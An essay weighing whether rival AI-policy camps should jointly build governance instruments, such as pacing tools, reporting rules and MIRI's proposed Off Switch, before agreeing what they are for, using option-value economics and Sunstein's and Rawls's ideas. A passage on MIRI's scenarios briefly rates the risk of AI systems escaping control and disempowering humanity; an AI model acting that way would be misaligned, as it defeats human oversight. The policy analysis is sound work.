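# Whether It Is Wise to Build Shared AI Governance Instruments Before Agreeing on Their Purpose

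## What it means to agree on an instrument and leave its purpose open

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement released on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to control how fast AI advances. They did not ask it to slow anything down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that day that they wanted the option of pacing to exist later, in case the technology outruns the people building it. Some of them might use that option to stop AI development altogether, and others hope never to use it. Much of AI policy now involves the question of whether it is wise for people who want such different things to build the tools together before they agree what the tools are for.

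The statement's signatories are worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, but every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow all of them together. The signatories' one request is that the US government back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools" with which people could deliberately set the pace of automated AI development at the frontier, the field's word for the most capable models at a given time. They do not specify which tools, who would hold them, or what would justify using them.

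*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public comments that seventy of the first signatories added. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow it. His colleague Joshua Achiam does not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research is the right target. He hopes the tools will not be "expansive or excessive", but thinks some capabilities may already justify pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google expects any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because, if somebody is going to try it anyway, he would rather they follow a researched plan than react to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help make it common knowledge that AI developers may need to coordinate, and would like them to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets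 involved.

The signatories' views range more widely than those four. Micah Carroll of OpenAI can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban on AI development, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, thinks talk of winning an AI race is nonsense and asks what the finish line would be in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). The signatories who wrote comments are a self-selected few, so their remarks show the range of opinion but are little evidence of how many signatories hold each view.

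The wording deliberately made this possible. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises the drafters for separating groundwork from intervention, choosing "pace" over "pause", and not spelling out the worst dangers, since people could then sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, objected to this vagueness. He pointed out that "address emerging risks" could refer to today's misbehaving models or to machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose and defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have lost many signatures.

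### Four groups and one set of tools

A group's *ends* are what it ultimately wants from AI policy, as opposed to the measures it supports along the way. Four groups matter here. They have no formal membership, and a person can belong to more than one.

*Halt advocates* want frontier AI development stopped, at least until someone can show that it is safe. One of them, Soares, says in his version of the statement that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research gets out of control. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, demanding in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they pause now (reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Sanders cited the signatories in support and described their request as "a pause button".

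By contrast, Dean Ball, who works on long-range strategy at OpenAI and signed the statement, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knows are thinking of a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That makes him a *pacing advocate*, someone who wants the speed of frontier development to be adjustable but makes no commitment to stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also advocates pacing, though its members are more worried than Ball is. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction. That definition covers both a three-month delay and a thirty-year one.

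*National-lead advocates* care most that their own country reaches advanced AI before its rivals. In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is his administration's new official name for AI. National-lead advocates need not oppose every slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and argues that restricting American companies would shrink that lead without eliminating it. Advocates can accept some pacing if they believe that estimate, but probably not if they think the lead is only weeks.

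Finally, *light-touch advocates* want AI developed with as little government restriction as possible. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports this warning alongside Trump's own preference for "tremendous self-policing". This position still leaves room for enforcing existing law, under which Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

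Suppose a government laboratory learns to measure how much AI research a model can do without human help. Advocates of four different policies might all vote to fund the laboratory, though they would use its measurements differently. A halt advocate would treat a high reading as evidence that development must stop. A pacing advocate would use the readings to track how fast development is moving. A national-lead advocate would compare them with what rival countries have and perhaps keep the best models away from foreign customers. A light-touch advocate could point to a low reading as a reason to leave a company alone.

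If the same laboratory were given the power to delay training runs, members of the coalition would start to disagree. Soares would want delays with no end date, Ball would want short ones, and Moore's comment suggests that he would want none unless foreign competitors faced the same delay. Light-touch advocates would mostly prefer that nobody had the power.

### What deferral is, and two things it is not

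An *instrument* here means a law, agency, technical system or legal power that someone can use to govern AI. Its *built capacity* is the staff, legal powers, data and technology it has once it exists. Its *controller* is the person or body that decides how to use it. *Deferral* means agreeing to build an instrument while leaving its purpose open.

Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, comes close to that definition in her comment on the statement. She writes that building the capacity is "not the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it", and that the later decision should require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus. Her reason for building early is that without tools there will be no choice at all. This is an appeal to *option value*, the worth of being able to choose later, when more is known.

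Deferral differs from compromise, in which each side gives something up and can usually see what. For example, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reckons that an AI bill could plausibly find the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but that overriding a presidential veto takes 67, plus 290 in the House, and that winning those extra votes might mean weakening the rules until they are not much use. A senator who accepts the weaker bill can read in its text what she has lost. Under deferral, neither the halt advocate nor the national-lead advocate has conceded anything yet, and whichever of them the controller does not favour will be disappointed later.

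Deferral also differs from agreeing on ends and arguing about means. The statement's signatories asked for an international effort. Lifland and colleagues think it may be better to start with American regulation and then extend it abroad, and Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. All of them want people to be able to slow frontier progress, but they disagree about how to achieve that. Better evidence about Chinese intentions, or about how well one government can monitor another's data centres, could lead them to agree.

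People dispute how much of the disagreement between the four groups is of this milder sort. thezvi holds that sincere disagreements over AI policy usually come from different expectations about how fast the technology will advance and what it will be able to do. If so, much of the apparent conflict over ends is disagreement about facts, and waiting should shrink it. That seems right for someone like Hadfield, who sees no danger yet and would presumably change his mind if progress sped up. It seems less right for Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his endorsement conflicted because he is deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Faster progress would give him more to be wary of. Time may therefore resolve a deferral that rests on ignorance, but it may not resolve one that rests on opposed wishes, and a text like the July statement mixes the two.

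### Instruments that inform, protect and compel

Some instruments gather information, such as tests of new models, duties to report incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The main American example is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute.

Other instruments are meant to protect, and the standard example is securing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and says that nobody in Congress likes this. Each group has its own reasons to want better security. Advocates of a national lead want to keep that lead, advocates of a halt would gain little from one if a stolen copy were still being improved elsewhere, and even advocates of light regulation expect the state to guard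 against theft.

Some instruments can compel, such as a licence, an export control or a power to halt training. The US administration has already used such powers on AI models, with few published rules. Fortune (2026) reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. In the same period, it reports, OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

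These kinds of instrument differ in how much depends on who controls them. Several groups can use the same published test result to argue for opposite conclusions. A lock on a model's weights mainly benefits the company that owns them and the country it operates in, but it does not stop anyone from deciding what to train next. A power to compel lets its controller decide whether a training run goes ahead or stops, and that decision binds even those who argued against it.

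An instrument can belong to more than one kind, so it is safer to classify it by what its controller can do with it than by its name. The weight-security law that Wiblin describes could require companies to fix their defences before they train more powerful models, and a condition on training is a power to compel. Testing can also become a power to compel. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the administration's framework for such models a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so it was still unclear which models it covered.

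### The question

When someone proposes a shared instrument, a group with its own ends has three options. It can defer, helping to build the instrument while leaving the purpose open; refuse, and oppose the instrument; or insist, giving its support only once the purpose is in the text. Deferring is wise for the group if it leaves the group better placed to achieve its own ends than refusing or insisting would.

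Deferring agreement on purpose has to be compared with what would actually happen if the group insisted on a purpose first or refused to take part. A group that insists may get an instrument with the right purpose, or no instrument if the others walk away. A group that refuses may lose its say in the design while the others build the instrument anyway. The choice should be judged by what the group could reasonably foresee when it made it, because a reckless deferral can turn out well by luck.

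Deferring agreement on purpose can therefore be wise for one group and unwise for another. Suppose a power to delay training runs had been created in December 2026 and given to the White House. Wiblin describes Trump as strongly against pacing the frontier and against any binding AI regulation. His officials were working through a voluntary accord with six AI companies, which agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). A national-lead advocate could expect the White House to use the power sparingly at home, and perhaps to trade it for restraint by China. A halt advocate could expect the power to go unused, and would have to hope for a different controller later. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats were due to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats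 from January, enough to pass bills through the House but too few to override a veto in either chamber.

Leaving an instrument's purpose open may sometimes suit all four groups, perhaps in the case of better security for model weights. It could also leave every group worse off, if Sawyer is right that badly prepared pacing does more harm than good.

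## The case for building capacity now and choosing its use later

Dawn Song argues for building early because people without tools will have no choice to make. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1970s, working out when it is better to delay a decision and how much the delay is worth. Their results usually favour waiting, but they support building early when preparation takes time.

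### When it pays to wait

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a paper on whether to develop a piece of wild land. Planners who preserve the land this year can still develop it next year, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have developed it. If they expect to learn more by next year about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an added benefit because it lets them act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit *quasi-option value*. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits omits it, and it exists even for planners who are indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached much the same result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, which showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

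Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, a firm that builds today can expect to make $600. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, can expect to make $773 in today's money, even though it gives up the first year's sale. The firm gains the extra $173 because it can choose not to build if the price falls.

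The result depends on uncertainty, learning and irreversibility together. A firm would gain nothing by waiting a year if it already knew next year's price, if it expected to learn nothing during the year, or if it could sell the factory back at cost.

Regulation often meets these conditions, because laws are hard to undo. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from the CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, argues that this kind of analysis forces lawmakers to admit how uncertain a rule's effects are. An expiry date does not make a law reversible. The paper mentions the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which was due to expire in 2005 but which Congress has extended several times since.

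The argument so far favors waiting, and an advocate of light-touch regulation could fairly cite it against building anything, but the advice changes when preparation takes time. The firm in the example can build its factory as soon as it knows the price. A government cannot slow AI development without staff who understand the models, data on what companies are training, and legal power over those companies. If assembling these takes longer than the danger takes to arrive, a government that waits to start will be unable to act in time.

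### An example with one decider

Suppose a single government is considering an instrument that can restrain AI development. Building the instrument costs 2. There is a 0.3 chance that AI turns out to be dangerous. Using the instrument gains 50 if there is danger and loses 20 if there is none, because the government will have held back a useful technology for nothing. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative. The government can do one of three things:

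- build, learn whether there is danger, and then choose: 0.3 × 50 − 2 = 13;
- build, and commit now to using the instrument: 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 20 − 2 = −1;
- not build: 0.

The freedom to leave the instrument unused is worth 14 here, which is the loss of 20 multiplied by the 0.7 chance that there is no danger and the government can avoid that loss. This is also the quasi-option value, because it is what a government that has built the instrument gains by learning the truth before it acts. Without the instrument, the government would gain nothing from learning the same truth.

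The decision to build hardly depends on the figure of 0.3, as the same sums show for other beliefs about the danger:

| Chance of danger | Build, then choose | Build and commit | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 41 | 0 |

Building capacity first and choosing its use later beats doing nothing for anyone who puts the chance of danger above 4%. Committing to a use in advance beats doing nothing only above about 31%, and even someone who is 90% sure of danger does slightly better by keeping the choice open. The argument appeals to coalitions because people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of nine can vote for the same budget without settling who is right.

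The example also shows how much lead time matters. If the government could build the instrument overnight, it would do better to wait for the evidence and build only if there was danger. That plan is worth 0.3 × (50 − 2) = 14.4, because it saves the building cost when there is no danger. If a government that waits has only a chance *s* of finishing in time, waiting is worth 14.4 × *s*. On these numbers, it should build early, which is worth 13, unless *s* is above about 0.9.

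This assumes that the government learns the truth before it has to choose. If its evidence is right only 80% of the time in either case, the instrument is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 7.2. If the evidence is right less than about 55% of the time, the government should not build the instrument. A power to act is therefore worth much less without some means of measuring the danger. The example also assumes that the same government makes every decision, and the results change if the instrument may pass to somebody with other aims.

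### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest argument of this kind for AI in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the capacity to regulate well later if necessary. They focus on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

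They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

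They do not try to prove the first, which they say others have debated at length. Even a reader who gives transformative AI a small chance can accept the rest, because building costs little compared with what is at stake.

The fourth assumption matters most, and Winter and Bullock support it mainly by citing the difficulty of hiring. Private pay for AI experts can be many times a government salary, American hiring procedures are slow, and both the United States and the European Union are struggling to fill key posts. This is good evidence that governments hire slowly in ordinary times, but weaker evidence of what they could do in an emergency, with money and political attention behind them. Winter and Bullock also assume that the need for regulation will become clear in time to act on it, although many of their proposals would make that more likely.

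Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend provide information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to a government agency, and independent auditors would later check both. Employees who told the government about serious risks would be legally protected, even if the company had broken no law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Governments would also test models themselves, share what they learned with each other, and hire more technical experts than they need today, perhaps including a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in a crisis. Winter and Bullock also propose detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights, which the government could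 encourage by making compliance a condition of grants and contracts.

Their advice on writing rules comes closest to the economic theory. They warn against writing details into statute when technology will make them outdated. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, while the legislature would have had to pass another bill. They apply the same reasoning to a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a larger bill. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so Congress would probably not have reversed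 the ban soon or replaced it with its own rules.

"Radical" refers to how much they would spend. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) quotes them saying governments should spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They reason that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of so large a change would repay the money many times over. The arithmetic is right, but the same reasoning applies equally to a 5% chance of making the outcome worse. The argument therefore depends on their judgement that these measures are unlikely to do harm.

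### How light the burden is

That judgement rests partly on the claim that the measures would cost AI companies almost nothing. Winter and Bullock describe them as policies that raise safety "without imposing significant costs on innovation". Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and abandoned after President Trump revoked the order behind it. They estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. None of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea in the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

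This supports the claim for reporting, but less so for the other measures. Winter and Bullock say that audits are more of a burden than reports, though still a fairly small one if the rules are well designed. Security standards would cost companies little because they would be voluntary. But if model weights need protection from a determined foreign intelligence service, adequate security may be expensive, and governments may have to impose real costs on companies to get it.

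### Whether optimists and pessimists should both want it

Winter and Bullock think people with very different expectations of AI should support the same measures. They consider an international treaty banning frontier development a bad policy with no realistic chance of adoption soon, but they tell supporters of such policies to back the measures while continuing to campaign for more. Writing alone in July, Bullock (2026) argued that most worldviews should prefer radical optionality to the status quo. Someone confident that strict regulation is worth its drawbacks would think radical optionality too weak, but better than nothing. He admitted that a libertarian might see it as giving the government new powers and promising that agencies will not invent reasons to use them.

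He answers the libertarian that companies also benefit from a competent government. If AI advances quickly and the public suddenly demands regulation, a government that understands the technology can respond with a narrow rule, while an ignorant one is more likely to pass something crude. In the example, doing nothing would then be worth less than 0, because the government would eventually act anyway and do it badly. This is a good argument for light-touch advocates who expect such a moment, but a poor one for those who think a government without staff or powers would be slower to interfere.

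Some light-touch advocates would rather leave the work to private regulators. Winter and Bullock reply that the two best-known proposals for private AI regulation, one by Dean Ball and one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, need a competent public office to decide which private regulators may operate. Their reply shows that even a mostly private system needs some public capacity, though perhaps much less than Winter and Bullock want.

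Halt advocates have a different reason to hesitate. Radical optionality combines building capacity with holding back from heavy regulation for now, and they want only the first. Supporting the new reporting rules would not hurt their cause if the alternative is no action at all, but it could set them back a long way if legislators treated those rules as a substitute for a halt. Winter and Bullock assume that campaigners can support the modest measures and keep pressing for a halt, which is plausible but depends on how much political attention AI receives.

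### Overuse and abuse

Building capacity to regulate may also make governments regulate too soon or too much. Winter and Bullock accept this risk, but argue that it would be short-sighted to cripple regulators on purpose and that elected politicians should supervise them instead. They add that the measures on their list "aren't weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports all their recommendations, doubts this. He points out that a sufficiently motivated government can turn an authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

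The reply works well for hiring, testing and whistleblower protection, since none of these lets an official stop a company from doing anything. It works less well for the flexible rules, because an agency could widen the definition of a frontier model and so require more companies to obey. The proposed conditional rules, which would take effect automatically if a specified event occurred, could be as binding as any other law.

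Supervision also helps, but only if the supervisors are themselves restrained. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House for supervision in the United States. The White House can restrain an overeager agency, but its supervision is no check on an overeager president. A commenter on Bullock's article noted the Supreme Court's June ruling that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and argued that this makes it harder to build up an expert staff there.

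How much a government should worry about overuse depends on how much harm a needless use would do. In the example above, that harm is only 20, so building the instrument is worthwhile unless the government would use it in more than nine out of ten cases without danger. If the harm were 100, using it in about one in five such cases would be enough to make building it not worthwhile. People who think restraining AI would merely delay some useful products should accept the instrument. For someone who thinks it would cause deaths, for example by holding up medical research, even a moderate tendency to overuse is a reason to refuse.

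Flexible rules can also weaken democratic control. American agencies must normally publish a draft rule and invite public comment. If Congress let them skip that step, they could act faster, but the public would have less say. Winter and Bullock concede the need for a balance, but they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something far less democratic, such as suddenly taking over AI development in a secret national project. This argument supports preparation in general, but it does not show that agencies need to skip public comment to be prepared.

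They take deliberate abuse most seriously. A government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and they are "basically convinced" that this danger should limit what powers it receives. They therefore do not recommend expanding emergency authorities such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how officials can misuse such powers, but acknowledge that officials might need them in a real emergency. They also suggest that Congress forbid officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

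Their most convincing answer to the fear of abuse is to leave out wider emergency powers, which removes the most dangerous powers instead of asking people to trust whoever holds them. But this also makes the instrument less useful. A government that followed their advice would probably recognise danger sooner, and would then have to rely on its existing powers or ask the legislature for new ones.

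### MIRI's Off Switch

MIRI's researchers think the power to stop AI development is the capacity that most needs building. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They want countries to use it eventually for a Halt, a global moratorium lasting until scientists have good reason to believe the work can safely resume, which they think could take decades. Since too few people agree with them yet, their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

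In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch would mean having the capability to impose fairly strenuous restrictions if the political will ever appeared. It would not mean shutting down AI development.

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries jointly build the means to monitor and restrict AI, and later use them. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build superhuman AI first and uses it to control development elsewhere. *Light-Touch* is close to the present, with companies making most decisions. In *Threat of Sabotage*, the great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that gets too far ahead. For each scenario, Barnett and Scher rate the danger of four kinds of catastrophe, including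 loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity, and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck under something like a permanent dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

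These ratings are their own judgements and assume that the Halt takes place. The ratings do not cover what happens if the Off Switch is built but left unused, or used for something else. The table therefore supports the Halt more than it supports deferral. A national-lead advocate deciding whether to help build the switch would want to know what happens if the other builders never agree to use it, or agree to use it only against the United States.

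Barnett and Scher nevertheless think the switch should attract people who do not share their fears, because the same monitoring would help governments deal with terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* suggests that few people would object to giving humanity a way to stop a technology that might end in catastrophe. That is true of the ability itself, but much less true of the machinery needed to find the world's advanced chips, monitor how people use them and enforce a decision on governments that object.

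MIRI, like Winter and Bullock, argues for starting now because capacity takes time to build, but its estimates of how long vary. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that building the switch would probably take "months or more", while the later summary warned that it could take years. If it would take only a few months, governments could more safely wait for better evidence.

Barnett and Scher have a stronger reason for haste, because they argue that the option to halt may expire. Training an advanced model now takes thousands of specialised chips, which are fairly easy to detect and come from a concentrated supply chain. If more countries learn to make the chips, or better methods reduce the number needed, governments will find it much harder to monitor dangerous development. Once anyone can download a sufficiently capable model, a global halt may no longer be possible. If they are right, a government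 that waits risks running out of time, as in the worked example, and also risks the instrument becoming impossible to build.

They recognise that a government might abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, and rate the danger of harmful lock-in as medium even in the scenario they favour. They propose to reduce this danger through collective enforcement, with the same obligations for every country, which they think is safer than a halt that the United States imposes after winning a race. Their list of roughly 400 research questions includes which authority should control the switch, what evidence should trigger it, how many false alarms the world should tolerate, and how to prevent an illegitimate seizure of it. These are reasonable questions to study further, but asking people to support the switch while all of them remain open is asking a lot, because people would have reason to fight for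 control of a power to stop AI development worldwide.

### The same argument for different instruments

Winter and Bullock make the same kind of argument as MIRI. Both say that people cannot yet agree on what to do about advanced AI, and that although people may know more later, by then they will have no time to prepare. Both therefore recommend building capacity now and deciding how to use it later.

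Winter and Bullock differ from Barnett and Scher over what is irreversible. Winter and Bullock stress that regulation is hard to undo, so they would keep options open by letting development continue while governments prepare. Barnett and Scher worry more that AI systems beyond human control would be impossible to undo. On their view, building such systems is like developing Arrow and Fisher's wild land, and keeping options open means stopping before anyone builds them. Economic theory does not settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about what AI will do.

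Winter and Bullock answer that losing benefits can be irreversible too. Advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a country that held it back would have lost that chance. They also expect authoritarian states to continue if democracies stop. This is a serious objection to a halt in one country, but a weaker one to the halt MIRI proposes, which would bind everyone. Their first point depends on whether a delay would lose the benefits or only postpone them. A thirty-year halt would certainly come too late for people who died waiting for better medicine. Barnett and Scher accept that loss because they expect the alternative to be extinction.

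The two proposals also differ in what a government would have when it recognised danger. Under MIRI's, it would already have the means to stop development, while under Winter and Bullock's it would have better information and more capable staff but might still need new powers. If those powers have an even chance of arriving in time, the capacity in the example is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 − 2 = 5.5 instead of 13. That is still well above zero, so even halt advocates should want it if nothing stronger is available. Winter and Bullock's caution about abuse lowers the value by 7.5 in this example, which is justified only if the wider powers would probably do at least that much harm.

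Existing law already gives the US government some power to intervene, and it has used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models. But export controls are a blunt way to manage AI development, and they do nothing to stop training in another country. If a danger required several governments to act together, the information and staff that Winter and Bullock recommend would help them recognise it, but they would still have to negotiate the means to stop it.

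## The case for agreeing without shared reasons, and how such agreements have fared

Option value gives people little reason to defer agreeing on a purpose if no evidence would change what they want, which may be true of halt advocates and national-lead advocates. Another argument for deferral is based on the premise that they will never agree. On this view, they can still cooperate usefully, and forcing them to agree on their aims first would destroy agreements that benefit them all.

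### Sunstein's argument

The idea comes from American legal theory. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how judges who hold different philosophies decide cases together. They agree on who should win and on a fairly narrow reason, without settling the fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. An *incompletely theorized agreement* is an agreement on what to do among people who do not agree on why. One supporter of a law protecting trade unions may value democracy at work while another wants fewer strikes, and both can vote for the same clause.

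Sunstein gives several reasons for leaving the theory unstated. This keeps a divided society stable and lets people show respect by not attacking each other's deepest beliefs unnecessarily. The losing side loses only the decision, without an official declaration that its whole outlook is wrong. People can also change their minds more easily later if they have not committed themselves to a grand principle. And judges, who are busy and of ordinary ability, are more likely to get a case right than a theory of justice.

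His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, begin with John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ over their ultimate standard often agree on "secondary ends", and suggest that such agreements matter in democratic discussion as well as in courts.

But Sunstein also warned that people who agree may all be wrong, and that a theory can sometimes reveal a prejudice they share or show that they have treated similar cases differently. He also thought it is more the role of elected politicians than of judges to decide questions of principle. That weakens the case for agreeing without shared reasons in AI policy, where legislators and officials make most of the decisions.

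A bigger difficulty in applying the argument to instruments is that agreeing to create one may not settle what it will do. Sunstein's judges have decided the case once they agree on the outcome, even without shared reasons, but a coalition that agrees to create a power to delay training runs has not yet decided whether anyone's run will be delayed. The halt advocate and the national-lead advocate have different reasons for voting yes, which Sunstein would accept, but they also expect different things to happen next. His argument works much better for instruments that do roughly the same thing whoever runs them, such as a law protecting whistleblowers and probably better security for model weights.

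Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech. People writing a constitution need such formulas. The July statement's request for tools to set the pace of AI development is closer to an abstract formula. People who disagree about what free speech covers can accept the phrase partly because courts will interpret it in each case, but the signatories named nobody to interpret what pacing means.

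### Truces and shared commitments

How long an agreement lasts may depend on why each side keeps to it. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, calls an agreement that rests only on self-interest or group interest a *modus vivendi*, and thinks it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". In his example, sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other because neither could win, and either would have stopped once it was strong enough.

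In an *overlapping consensus*, each side supports the arrangement for moral reasons from its own beliefs. A Protestant who thinks that God forbids forced conversion will tolerate Catholics even in a town where Protestants hold all the power. The advantage, according to *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, a commentary on Rawls, is that moral support should survive a change in the distribution of power.

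One way to classify an AI agreement is to ask what each group would do with the instrument if it no longer needed the others. Each of the four groups would do something different with a power to delay training, so an agreement to create that power is a modus vivendi. Whistleblower protection comes closer to an overlapping consensus, because people in all four groups can believe that an employee who sees a serious danger should be free to report it. Weight security falls somewhere between the two, because the groups support it mostly out of self-interest, but their interests would not change much if one of them won an election.

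Rawls meant agreement on principles of justice for a society's main institutions, not on a single law or agency. Still, citizens who share such principles will usually obey a law they voted against, because they accept the legislature's right to pass it. If the groups let Congress decide how an instrument is used, they can rely on that acceptance. They can rely on it much less if they let one official decide, and hardly at all if the agreement is between the United States and China.

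Rawls may have underrated self-interest. Political scientists such as Adam Przeworski have modelled democracies in which parties with no moral commitment still accept defeat, because they expect to win a later election and a revolt would leave them worse off than waiting. This kind of truce can survive large shifts in power, but it requires the losers to believe that they will get another turn, and some people in AI policy do not. A halt advocate may think that one wrong decision would kill everyone, and a national-lead advocate may think that the first country to build superhuman AI will stay ahead for good, so neither has much reason to accept defeat.

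Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus, as people who live under fair institutions come to value them for their own sake. Religious toleration took generations to develop this way. The July signatories believe automated AI research may be close, which would leave very little time for a similar process.

### Stix and Maas on AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to two groups of AI policy scholars. The near-term group was concerned with harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the long-term group with AI that might one day match or surpass people. Stix and Maas feared that if the two groups quarrelled in public, policymakers would treat them as competing interest groups and listen to neither. They thought nanotechnology had suffered in this way after two of its leading scientists argued publicly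 in 2003. They preferred the example of the scientists who united against missile defence systems and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The disagreement has to be intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. There also has to be an urgent practical problem that both groups want to solve. They suggested four areas where this might be true:

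- norms for publishing research that people could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on opaque systems that steer what citizens see and think.

Both groups could want the same rule in each of these areas. A near-term scholar might support restricting opaque systems because companies use them to manipulate customers. A long-term scholar might support the same restriction for fear that a future regime could use such systems to make its values permanent.

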